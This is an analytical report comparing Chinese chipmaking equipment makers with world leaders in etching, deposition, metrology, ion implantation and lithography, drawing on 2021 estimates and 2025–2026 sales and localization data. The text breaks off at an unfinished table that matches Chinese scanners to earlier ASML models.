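# How far Chinese makers of chip manufacturing equipment trail the world leaders, by type of tool

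## The types of tool and the 2021 estimates of China's lag in each

Chipmaking equipment, also called semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), is the machinery that chip factories, or fabs, use to make and check computer chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands build nearly all of it, and Chinese fabs depend on their machines, although the Chinese government has been paying for the development of domestic replacements. Analysts usually estimate the lag of these replacements in years. Estimates from 2021 range from zero years for etching to at least 12 for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light.

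*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) estimates that Chinese firms had 1 percent of the world market for fab tools in 2019, compared with 44 percent for American firms, 29 percent for Japanese firms and 23 percent for European firms. It was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Later authors still cite CSET's 2021 reports on this question.

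### One wafer's path through the machines

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is typically 300 mm across in modern fabs. The fab builds circuits on the wafer in layers, sometimes dozens of them, and sends the wafer through much the same sequence of machines for each layer.

A deposition tool first lays down a thin film. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), the film forms from a vapour. In physical vapour deposition (PVD), the tool vaporises a solid or liquid, which condenses on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition, a slower and finer form of CVD, can add a film one atom thick. The leading suppliers are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands. The main Chinese suppliers are Naura and Piotech.

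In lithography, a machine called a track coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A scanner then shines light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto the resist, and the track develops the resist like photographic film. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. ASML and Nikon make the next most advanced kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which shine 193 nm light through water. China's scanner maker is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). Tokyo Electron dominates the market for tracks, and Kingsemi is the Chinese entrant.

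An etching tool then carves the printed pattern into the film underneath. Dry etching uses gases and can cut straight down, which is necessary for fine features. Wet etching uses liquids and is mostly used for cleaning. Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials lead in dry etching, and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) is the strongest Chinese firm. Cleaning tools, which come mostly from Screen and Tokyo Electron, wash off the debris. The Chinese firms Naura and Kingsemi also sell them.

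On some layers, the fab uses ion implanters to embed atoms in the silicon instead of etching it, which changes how well the silicon conducts. Applied Materials and Axcelis make most of these tools, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) is a minor producer. Diffusion furnaces do a related job with heat. Tokyo Electron and Kokusai make them, as does Naura. A polishing tool then flattens the surface for the next layer, a step called chemical mechanical planarization. Applied Materials and Japan's Ebara are the leading makers of polishing tools, and Hwatsing is the top Chinese maker.

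Process control tools monitor the wafer throughout fabrication. Metrology tools check whether films and lines have the right dimensions, and inspection tools look for defects. The American firm KLA is the leader. Of the Chinese makers of these tools, Khan and colleagues discuss RSIC the most.

### What "years behind" can refer to

A claim that China is ten years behind in some tool can mean several things. One is the vintage gap, the number of years since the leading firm sold a machine comparable to China's best. If a Chinese firm's newest machine in 2021 matched one that the leader sold in 2009, the vintage gap was 12 years. This gap describes the present, and in principle anyone with both machines could check it. But the answer depends heavily on what counts as comparable. Khan (2021) points out in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010, but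 the technology became viable for mass production only in 2020. Two analysts assessing the same Chinese prototype will get vintage gaps ten years apart if one uses the first date and the other uses the second.

Time to parity is a forecast of how many years China needs to reach a stated level. The level may be a fixed milestone, such as the best machine on sale today, or the frontier, which keeps moving. If Chinese toolmakers have a vintage gap of G years and cover r years of the leaders' past progress in each calendar year, they reach today's best machine after G/r years. If the leaders also keep up their past pace, the Chinese firms catch up with them after G/(r − 1) years, or never if r is 1 or less. With a gap of 10 years and r equal to 2, they reach the fixed milestone in 5 years and the frontier in 10. Real progress is less steady than this, but forecasts that seem to contradict each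 other sometimes have different targets.

The third measure is a count of nodes, which are generations of chip manufacturing process labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The labels no longer correspond to the size of features on the chip, as they once did, and Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, compare them to "4G" and "5G" in mobile networks. Node counts suit lithography fairly well, because a scanner's light source and optics tie it to a range of nodes. They suit other tools less well because some of these, as Khan noted, are less specific to a node. A statement that an etcher or a furnace "supports 14 nm" therefore doesn't specify how many of the steps in a 14 nm process it can do.

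All of these measures apply to chips as well as to tools, and people often confuse the two lags. In early 2021 China's best fabs made small quantities of 14 nm chips, which Khan placed three generations and six years behind the 5 nm state of the art. By 2023 the leading Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, had a 7 nm process in volume production, five years after Taiwan's TSMC. According to IET's *China is five years behind the West in chipmaking, report finds*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, also estimated a lag of roughly five years in high-volume manufacturing of cutting-edge chips. These figures don't measure how far Chinese tools lag. SMIC made its 7 nm chips with foreign equipment, as Grunewald and Phenicie note, and a fab that can import tools can get well ahead of its domestic suppliers.

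In one category, etching, Chinese tools were in use on a more advanced production line than any in China. TSMC was using AMEC's etchers in its 5 nm process while the best Chinese fabs were still at 14 nm.

### CSET's assessments

Khan and colleagues rated Chinese capability in each type of tool from none to high and listed the rating beside the Chinese share of the world market in 2019. In the table, "dielectric" means an insulating film, and atomic layer etching is the most precise form of dry etching.

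| Type of tool | Chinese capability | Chinese share of 2019 world market |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None in EUV or immersion DUV; moderate in older types, with limited use for mass production | 2.8% in i-line machines, an old type that Chinese firms sell mostly for packaging; 0% in more advanced scanners |
| Deposition | Moderate in plasma and low-pressure CVD; low in atomic layer deposition and PVD; none in high-temperature CVD | 0.7% in plasma CVD; 1.0% in atomic layer deposition; 1.0% in PVD |
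| Dry etching | High, down to 5 nm for dielectrics; none in atomic layer etching | 2.9% in dielectric etching; under 1% in conductor etching |
| Ion implantation | Low: 28 nm and above, for specialised chips and solar cells | Under 2% |
| Process control | Minimal: some measuring tools for 14 nm and above; none for photomask inspection | 3.4% in measuring critical dimensions; 1.3% in defect inspection; 0% in photomask inspection |

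Polishing, which the table leaves out, got a moderate rating (14 nm and above) and a share of 1.1 percent.

The ratings are Khan and colleagues' own judgement. Some of the node figures behind them appear to rest on what Chinese firms advertise, and Khan and colleagues describe a few, including Piotech's 5 nm deposition tool, as "purportedly" achieved. They gave SMEE no credit for its plan to produce a 28 nm immersion scanner by 2021 or 2022, because no such machine was on sale. Capability and market share were only loosely related. China had a larger share in tools for measuring critical dimensions, where its capability was minimal, than in dielectric etching tools, where it was high. With shares this small, one or two customers can change which is larger.

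The markets for these tools also differ in size. Fabs spent $8.9 billion on EUV and immersion scanners in 2019, and Chinese firms had neither type to sell. The market for ion implanters, another tool in which Chinese firms were weak, was only a little over $1 billion.

Later in 2021 CSET published *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a study of the toolmakers alone by Will Hunt, Saif Khan and Dahlia Peterson. It found serious weaknesses in almost every type of tool, above all in photolithography, metrology and inspection. Before the study appeared, Khan had drawn on it to estimate that China would probably need at least a decade to develop the most advanced tools of the day, such as EUV scanners, with enough speed and yield for mass production. He added that China might never succeed with EUV. This was the closest CSET came to expressing the lag in years, and it measures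 the time China would need to match the best machines of 2021, not whatever ASML would be selling in 2031.

The forecast was also conditional. Hunt, Khan and Peterson thought that the pace would depend on China's access to five "accelerants":

- **Components.** Toolmakers buy many specialised parts from outside suppliers and assemble them. A Chinese scanner maker that can import light sources and optics skips years of work on them.
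- **Subsidies.** The authors expected billions of dollars over five years, probably more than such a young industry could absorb efficiently. Toolmakers had not been first in line until then: by Khan's figures, equipment and materials together got 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in state support, and fabs got 65 percent.
- **Explicit knowledge.** Chinese firms can take foreign machines apart and copy them, or steal designs.
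- **Tacit know-how.** Some of what engineers know exists in no document. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few returned, but those who did often got senior jobs.
- **Collaboration with fabs.** A new tool needs years of trial on real wafers before it is fast and reliable enough to sell widely, and Chinese toolmakers had trouble finding fabs willing to go through this with them.

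The last item seems to explain a good part of the lag outside lithography. A fab that can buy a proven machine from Applied Materials has little reason to risk its output on an unproven one, so the unproven machine doesn't get the trial that could prove it. If the fab is cut off from the foreign supplier, it has more reason to try the unproven machine.

CSET also surveyed a small panel of seven semiconductor industry experts in 2021. The results given here come secondhand from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The experts rated "talent with technical know-how" as the most important input that Chinese toolmakers were short of, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to machines for inspection put together. That fits the weight that Hunt, Khan and Peterson gave to returning engineers. The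 survey also asked when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. The AI Futures Project reasonably considers this wording too vague to be of much use, since one expert may have had in mind a firm that sells older scanners abroad at a profit, and another a rival to ASML in EUV.

### EqualOcean's estimates in years

The fullest 2021 estimates of the lag in years come from EqualOcean, a research firm that serves investors in the Chinese market. Its *China Chips* (Wang and Huang, 2021), published that October, gives the gap for each of nine types of tool and the node that the best Chinese product of each type had reached.

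| Type of tool | Gap in years | Best Chinese tool, by node |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | 0 | 5/7 nm |
| Cleaning | 4 | 14 nm |
| Diffusion | 5 | 14 nm |
| Polishing | 5 | 14 nm |
| Coating and developing (tracks) | 8 | 28 nm |
| Testing and inspection | 8 | 28 nm |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 9 | 28 nm, with 14 nm on trial |
| Ion implantation | 10 | 28 nm |
| Lithography | At least 12 | 90 nm |

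"Gap" means different things for different tools. The four-year figure for cleaning is how far China trailed in 2021, which Wang and Huang inferred from how long Japanese firms had taken to make the same progress. The figures for diffusion, polishing, deposition, ion implantation and lithography are forecasts of how long China will need to catch up. Wang and Huang don't explain how they derived the figure for tracks. If the five-year estimates are read as forecasts, China was due to catch up in those tools in October 2026. The forecast date for lithography is 2033 at the earliest.

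The second and third columns move together almost perfectly. Tools at 14 nm are listed as four or five years behind, tools at 28 nm as eight to ten, and the 90 nm scanner as 12 or more. Wang and Huang seem to have mostly converted node gaps into years, then adjusted for market concentration and the expected severity of American restrictions. If so, the nine figures contain less independent information than they seem to, and the problems with node labels affect them too. Sources also count nodes differently. Wang and Huang treat the step from 14 nm to 5/7 nm in polishing as a single node, while Khan counted three generations between 14 nm and 5 nm.

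Some rows also have specific problems. The leading polishing product that Wang and Huang name is a DuPont polishing pad, which is a consumable and not a machine. Their testing row groups KLA, which makes tools for checking wafers during production, with Advantest and Teradyne, which make testers for chips. The heading of that row gives eight years, but the text says that catching up in under ten would be difficult. The problems with this row matter because EqualOcean and CSET disagree about process control (metrology and inspection). CSET's Hunt, Khan and Peterson placed it among the worst Chinese weaknesses, alongside lithography, while EqualOcean's Wang and Huang rate China as stronger in it than in deposition and ion implantation. CSET's ordering deserves more trust here because CSET assessed process control separately from chip testing.

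The two lithography estimates are close but are for different milestones. Khan estimated that China would need at least 10 years to mass-produce chips with its own EUV-class machines. Wang and Huang estimated that it would need at least 12 years to reach the world's advanced level and make all the components at home. Because they required both, they thought 15 years might be the better estimate. They then applied the 12 to 15 years to the entire Chinese supply chain, arguing that its weakest link determines when China becomes self-sufficient.

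*An Overview of the Most Competitive Domestic Equipment Substitutes* (2021), by the market research firm TrendForce, estimates the share of Chinese foundries' equipment purchases that went to Chinese suppliers in 2020. It puts that share at about 26 percent for polishing tools, 24 percent for etching, 23 percent for cleaning, 10 percent for deposition, 5 percent for ion implantation and 1 percent for lithography. These localization rates are far higher than CSET's world shares because they cover Chinese demand alone. They rank the tools in much the same order as EqualOcean's estimates in years, with polishing, etching and cleaning in front and lithography last. The sources agree less well on nodes. For deposition, TrendForce puts Chinese suppliers at 14 nm, Wang and Huang put CVD at 28 nm, and Khan and colleagues list nodes from 5 nm to 28 nm depending on the film and the method.

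### Was there really no gap in etching?

Wang and Huang estimated zero lag in dry etching because AMEC's dry etcher for 5/7 nm had made it a supplier to TSMC. TSMC could buy from anyone, so its purchases are much better evidence that AMEC's etcher is competitive than a specification sheet would be. Khan and colleagues called AMEC's etchers perhaps the most advanced tools that any Chinese equipment firm sold, and noted that the United States had dropped dry etching tools from its export control list in 2016 because China had become competitive in them.

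But TSMC did not use AMEC's machines for the finest features, such as those in complex transistor structures. A 5 nm process has many etching steps, many of which cut features much coarser than the smallest on the chip. Fabs approve a tool for each step separately, so an etcher can be in daily use on a 5 nm line and still be unable to do the hardest work there. The smallest features below 10 nm require atomic layer etching of both conductors and dielectrics, and in 2021 no Chinese firm had a tool for it.

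The market for atomic layer etching tools, which Chinese firms lacked, was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, against nearly $11 billion for conductor and dielectric etching as a whole. Without these tools, though, a fab with only Chinese etchers could not have made a 5 nm chip. The line between tool types is not sharp, because some foreign vendors build atomic layer etching into ordinary dry etchers of the kind AMEC already made, and Khan and colleagues thought AMEC was probably working on it. Chinese firms were also weak in conductor etching, the largest part of the market, worth $6.5 billion in 2019. Naura made conductor etchers, but Chinese firms had under 1 percent of sales. The estimate of "no gap" was therefore roughly right for AMEC's dielectric etchers on the steps where TSMC used them, but wrong for etching as a whole.

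## What sales and factory use show about etch, deposition and metrology

Chinese toolmakers' sales of most types of machine have grown substantially since 2021. The buyers are mainly Chinese fabs, which, unlike TSMC, have reasons besides quality to choose Chinese tools. Sales have risen fastest in etching, deposition and polishing, and have only recently become significant in metrology, inspection and ion implantation.

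### World market shares, 2019 to 2024

In July 2025 CSET published market shares based on data from TechInsights, a research firm that collects revenue figures from toolmakers and fills the gaps with public information and modelling. Each seller is counted under its owner's country. Mattson, a US-based maker of tools for stripping off photoresist, counts as Chinese because Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016.

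Chinese firms had 11 percent of the $18.5 billion market for dry etchers in 2024, up nine percentage points from 2019. AMEC and Naura had around 5 percent each. American firms still had 59 percent and Japanese firms 29 percent.

In deposition, the Chinese share rose from 2 to 7 percent, but the gains were uneven. Naura's share of physical vapour deposition rose from 1 to 10 percent, while nearly all of Piotech's gains in chemical vapour deposition came in the last two years of the period. In atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips depend on, Chinese firms gained no share and held less than 1 percent.

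Chinese makers' market share changed most suddenly in polishing, rising from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, and Hwatsing accounted for nearly all of the increase. Its machines can't have improved that much in a year, so Chinese fabs probably moved their orders to it. CSET cautions that market share lags behind innovation and doesn't measure specific capabilities. It found Chinese gains in six segments of the equipment market, which did not include process control or ion implantation.

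### From world share to localization rate

Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their share of the Chinese market (the localization rate) is higher than their share of the world market. In dry etching, their 11 percent of the $18.5 billion world market is about $2.0 billion. Figures from the industry association SEMI (2026) imply that China accounted for about 42 percent of world spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024. If that also held for dry etchers, fabs in China spent about $7.8 billion on them. If Chinese toolmakers sold only to those fabs, the localization rate was 2.0/7.8, or 26 percent.

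The localization rate can also rise without Chinese makers gaining on foreign rivals. China's share of world equipment spending fell to 36 percent in 2025, as Taiwan and South Korea bought more. If Chinese makers' world share in dry etching had stayed at 11 percent, their localization rate there would still have risen to 30 percent.

Three sets of localization rates for 2025 are available. The first comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as reported by several news outlets and in TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The second is in *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*, by the market research firm Yole Group. The third is in *China Semicap*, by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) at the investment firm Bernstein.

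| Type of tool | Industry association | Yole Group | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 35% | 23% | 21% |
| Etching | Over 40% | Over 30%, with cleaning | 31%, dry etching only |
| Deposition | Over 40% | Over 30% | 27% |
| Polishing | – | Over 30%, with wafer thinning | – |
| Ion implantation | – | About 12% | 13% |
| Metrology and inspection | 25% | About 12% | 10% |
| Tracks | – | About 12% | Low single digits |
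| Lithography | 18% | Under 5% | Low single digits |

The sources rank the tools in much the same order, but the association's rate is the highest in every row that includes one. Neither TrendForce nor *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) explains how the association arrived at its rates.

Yole and Deloitte China disagree about how much Chinese firms sold. Yole puts the market at $46.7 billion, and its figures imply Chinese sales of about $11 billion. Deloitte, which also arrives at 35 percent, uses a market of $55.9 billion, according to Financial News' *Threat to South Korea's Semiconductor Market Intensifies* (2026). Its figures imply Chinese sales of almost $20 billion. Market size doesn't explain Deloitte's higher rate, because a larger market would lower the rate for the same sales.

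The estimates may differ partly because they count different firms and products. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*, put Chinese equipment firms' total 2024 sales at RMB 85.3 billion, or about $12 billion. That is 24 percent of all equipment spending in China that year, close to the association's 25 percent. Lin and colleagues, who count only equipment for processing wafers, put the share at 16 percent. The association may therefore be including equipment for testing and packaging finished chips, and Chinese firms are strong in some kinds of tester. Even so, for their share to rise from 25 to 35 percent in a year, Chinese firms' sales would have to grow by 40 percent in a flat market, and Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, grew by 31 percent.

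This can't explain the gap within a single type of tool. For lithography, the association may be counting machines instead of money. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* estimates ASML's equipment sales that year at $27.5 billion. About a third came from China, so Chinese firms would have needed sales of at least $2 billion to have 18 percent of the market by value. Yet the 421 orders that state-backed bodies placed for Chinese lithography tools and parts in 2025 came to only about $120 million, an average of under $300,000 each. These orders are only part of the market, but they suggest cheap equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* also attributes most of the 18 percent to older types and packaging tools. In a count of machines, a packaging tool counts the same as an immersion scanner that costs many times more.

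The lower rates seem more reliable. Zhou and Li (2026), analysts at a Chinese brokerage, estimated 20 percent overall for 2024 and expected 22 percent for 2025. CSET's world shares, converted as above, also fit the lower rates, giving localization rates for 2024 of 26 percent in dry etching and 17 percent in deposition. The growth that Lin and colleagues report implies similar rates for 2024, 23 and 16 percent, if total spending on these tools was flat in 2025. Bernstein also has no obvious motive to make the sales of Naura, AMEC and Piotech look small, since it recommends their shares to investors.

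All of these sources show localization rising. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the overall rate at 8 percent in 2021 and forecasts 39 percent by 2030.

### Why a sale is weak evidence about the lag

Chinese fabs may have to buy domestic machines even if they are not the best available. According to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), officials typically reject applications to build or expand a fab unless at least half of the new equipment is Chinese. The rule is unpublished, and Reuters learned of it from three unnamed people. Officials relax it for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not fully available. *Innovation under Pressure* (*American Affairs*, 2026) describes the rule as aimed mainly at memory and at logic chips above 28 nm. TrendForce, citing a Japanese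 press report, says the target for mature processes may rise to around 70 percent by 2027.

Under such a rule, SMIC might buy a Naura etcher because it is as good as Lam Research's or because SMIC needs another Chinese machine to reach 50 percent, so the purchase is weak evidence of how far Naura trails now. The purchase can still help Naura narrow the gap later, because it gives Naura a trial on real wafers, which Chinese toolmakers used to lack. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and other Chinese fabs "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" before the American restrictions of 2023.

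Outside China, sales are biased against Chinese tools. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) lists purchasing restrictions at major foreign chipmakers and under the American CHIPS Act among the obstacles for Chinese suppliers, so a Chinese tool that matched its rivals might still sell badly abroad.

Most of the growth has also been in mature-node and specialty production, as Yole notes, and the localization rate counts a dollar spent on a 28 nm line the same as one spent on a 7 nm line. Stockpiling foreign tools also lowers the rate while it lasts and raises it afterwards. ASML's and KLA's sales in China fell somewhat in 2025 after years of fast growth, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that Chinese fabs had bought ahead of need.

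A Chinese machine may also contain many foreign parts, yet its whole price counts as a domestic purchase. Ye and colleagues, who work at Chinese research institutes and industry alliances, list radio-frequency power supplies, vacuum pumps and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place among the key components. They judge that Chinese component makers still struggle to meet the precision and reliability that toolmakers and fabs demand. A fab with 50 percent Chinese equipment may therefore depend on foreign suppliers for many of the parts in that equipment, as well as for the other half.

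### Which steps and nodes the tools have reached

AMEC has the strongest record in etching. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, the memory makers YMTC and CXMT use its etchers in high-volume production. YMTC makes 3D NAND, a flash memory with cells stacked in hundreds of layers, and an etcher has to cut very deep, narrow holes through the stack. Logic node labels don't describe the difficulty of this work. The claim that AMEC's etchers work at "5 nm and beyond" for logic chips comes from public marketing material.

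At the end of 2024, AMEC had more than 4,000 etching chambers installed of the type used mainly for insulating films, and 1,025 of the type used for silicon and other conductors, where Chinese firms had been weak in 2021. (A chamber is the compartment that holds the wafer, and one machine can have several.) In China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), AMEC's chairman put the total for all of its tools at over 8,800 by June 2026. He also said AMEC's etching and film technologies had reached atomic-level precision. If so, AMEC may have closed part of the 2021 gap in atomic layer etching, but he named no customer or production step.

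The evidence from TSMC has become less clear. In January 2026 TrendForce passed on a Chinese report that AMEC's 5 nm etcher had entered validation on TSMC's advanced lines. Validation comes before production use, but TSMC was already using AMEC etchers in its 5 nm process by 2021, so the report may concern a new model or a different process step, or it may be old news. *Innovation under Pressure* also mentions 2025 reports that TSMC had stopped using Chinese tools in its 2 nm fabs, which it could have done for political reasons as easily as technical ones.

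Naura is a step behind AMEC in etching for advanced logic but sells a wider range of tools. Two unnamed people told Reuters in late 2025 that SMIC was testing Naura's etchers on a 7 nm line, soon after Naura had deployed them at 14 nm. Reuters called the tests early-stage, and neither company responded to its questions. Naura also supplies etchers for memory chips with more than 300 layers. TrendForce, citing Chinese reports, says Naura's furnaces make up over 60 percent of the "equipment" on SMIC's 28 nm lines, which presumably means that share of the furnaces.

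Piotech's best-documented progress is in memory. According to the same reports, its share of the plasma deposition tools on YMTC's 3D NAND lines doubled from 15 to 30 percent. That is good evidence of production use, since YMTC would be unlikely to double its reliance on a tool that ruined wafers, but it doesn't show which logic nodes Piotech's machines can handle.

Lam Research's sales are better evidence about advanced logic than most of these reports. In 2025 its revenue in China rose 36 percent, while Tokyo Electron's fell 20 percent and Applied Materials' fell 12 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to new demand from advanced logic fabs, where Lam has a larger share, and note that export bans don't cover most dry etchers. So Chinese fabs bought many more American etchers when they expanded their most demanding production, even though AMEC and Naura also offered etchers.

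Chinese firms' sales of ion implanters grew by 86 percent in 2025 from a very low base. Naura, which recorded its first revenue from these tools that year, accounted for 27 percent of those sales. Ye and colleagues report that Chinese implanters for 300 mm wafers have entered the market in volume, but don't say for which nodes.

In April 2026, TrendForce assessed that the leading Chinese firms have early tools capable of 7 nm, and that the main barrier to qualifying them for good yields is the lack of a deep feedback loop with fabs. It did not rate each type of tool separately. TrendForce and the reports about Naura both give estimates in nodes, and neither gives a new figure in years to compare with the 2021 estimates for etching, deposition, metrology or ion implantation.

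### Metrology and inspection

Ye and colleagues name Skyverse, Jingce and Dongfang Jingyuan among the main Chinese makers of inspection tools but don't give their nodes. SiCarrier, a newer firm with links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools in March 2025, including some for metrology, but *Innovation under Pressure* treats its claims about scale and customers as unverified. The evidence for this category is therefore mostly commercial. Chinese firms' sales of process control tools grew by 63 percent in 2025, but they still had only about a tenth of the Chinese market. Lin and colleagues say KLA faced very limited local competition.

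Naura (2026) reported revenue of RMB 39.35 billion, about $5.5 billion, compared with KLA's $12.7 billion. An earlier, widely reported ranking had placed Naura fifth in the world by 2025 sales, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which would put it ahead of KLA (Ma, 2026, *China narrows semiconductor gap*). That ranking, by the Japanese research firm Global Net, relied partly on estimates. Even if Naura had overtaken KLA, that would not have shown that China was catching up in metrology or inspection, because Naura doesn't list either among its main products.

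Inspection tools are probably harder to replace than etchers because a fab has more trouble telling whether a new inspection tool works. If a Chinese etcher cuts a trench too wide, a trusted metrology tool will reveal it, and engineers can adjust the process or return the machine. But a fab may not discover that a Chinese inspection tool missed a defect until finished chips fail weeks later, after it has processed many more wafers. A fab trying out unproven Chinese etchers and deposition tools therefore has more reason to keep its KLA machines.

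Inspection technology is also closer to lithography, where China is weakest. An optical inspection tool needs a bright, stable light source, precise lenses or mirrors, and a stage that moves the wafer quickly and accurately. Its software has to separate real defects from harmless variation, and suppliers can improve it with examples from many fabs. KLA has collected such examples for decades from the world's most advanced production lines, while its Chinese competitors have mostly had access to Chinese fabs. An etching firm can start with the coarser steps of an advanced process and work towards the finer ones, as AMEC did at TSMC. An inspection firm can start with large defects, but the smallest defects are often the ones that limit yield at an advanced node.

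## Lithography: comparing Chinese machines with ASML's past models

SMEE has been developing DUV scanners since 2002, but Chinese fabs still use hardly any of them to print chips. Projects linked to Huawei now seem to be ahead of SMEE, though nearly all information about their machines comes from unnamed sources. Any estimate of the lithography lag therefore depends on which Chinese machines the analyst counts and which ASML machines they resemble.

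### What separates one generation of scanner from the next

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows roughly from a short formula:

R = k × λ / NA

R is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. The factor k depends on the rest of the process, and 0.3 is a realistic value.

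Older DUV scanners use krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers, with a wavelength of 248 nm, and newer ones use argon fluoride (ArF) lasers, at 193 nm. With air between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture (NA) reaches about 0.93, so a "dry" ArF scanner can print lines about 62 nm wide. Replacing the air with water raises the NA to 1.35 and reduces the line width to 43 nm. An EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 can print lines 12 nm wide.

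These are real lengths, unlike node labels. An immersion scanner can make 28 nm chips mostly with single exposures. Making 7 nm chips requires multipatterning, which means exposing one layer several times to print finer features than a single exposure allows. The exposures have to line up to within a few nanometres, so the scanner needs very good overlay (alignment accuracy) as well as good resolution.

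### SMEE's claims and deliveries

The only machines SMEE has sold steadily are i-line machines, an old type. According to the AI Futures Project, SMEE's KrF scanner brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before the company discontinued it for lack of interest. In 2011, SMEE built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry ArF scanner for the 90 nm node. It claimed in May 2025 that its 90 nm machine had entered mass production, but the AI Futures Project considers the machine's sales negligible. In 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that domestic lithography equipment was "only theoretically usable".

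SMEE's record with immersion scanners is worse. TechPowerUp reported in 2021 that the company planned to deliver a 28 nm machine in the fourth quarter of that year, but it missed the date. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, but the post soon disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* dates the machine's formal introduction to late 2023 but notes that SMEE's website still didn't list it. The best scanners on the site were the SSA600 series.

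In December 2025 China's Ministry of Science and Technology announced a contract worth about RMB 110 million ($16 million) for an SMEE scanner called the SSC800/10. TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025) cites Chinese trade reports that it is a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nm, so SMEE's best-documented recent sale is of a machine with an older kind of laser than the SSA600 has. The "800" in the name had led to speculation that this was SMEE's 28 nm machine, the SSA800.

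In March 2026, SMEE staff at a Shanghai trade fair said that the company's lithography systems were in mass production, and City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* described the technology as 100 percent in-house. In November, SMEE claimed that over 90 percent of the key components in its lithography systems were domestic and that the systems were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Domestic parts would protect SMEE from export controls, but their share doesn't indicate which nodes its machines can print.

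### The newer scanners and the EUV prototype

In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a 28 nm immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up owned by the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. The report quoted two anonymous sources (Ma 2025). SMIC hoped to use multipatterning to make 7 nm chips with the machine. According to TrendForce's summary of the report, early results were promising, but new DUV scanners typically need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production.

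A year later the *Financial Times* reported that China's flagship scanner, apparently Yuliangsheng's, uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Only a few companies can make such lenses. If the report is right, Yuliangsheng can build a scanner around a foreign lens, which is impressive but doesn't bring China much closer to making its own. Yuliangsheng would also struggle to build many scanners this way.

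In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* described an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai that planned to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The next day, Potkin's Reuters report *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The name came from one unnamed person, who also said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its scanner needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

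Corporate records confirm that two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1.0 billion), and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. They don't confirm that it has built a scanner, and none of the companies involved responded to Reuters. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported two days later that Aishengna had delivered its first five scanners. Its planned output is small for "mass production". ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, and Aishengna plans to make about 4 percent of that number in 2026 and 15 percent in 2027.

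The evidence for a Chinese EUV machine also comes from unnamed people. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* repeats Reuters' main findings that the machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The team had used parts from older ASML machines. The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic, as Asia Times notes.

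One piece of Chinese EUV hardware has appeared in public, a prototype light source with an output of 15 watts that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed in October 2026. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's first high-volume EUV scanners had sources of about 250 watts, and a dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer.

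### Matching machines

Analysts usually estimate a vintage gap from such reports by product matching, which means finding the past ASML machine most similar to China's best one.

| Chinese machine | Closest match | Vintage gap |
|---|---|---|
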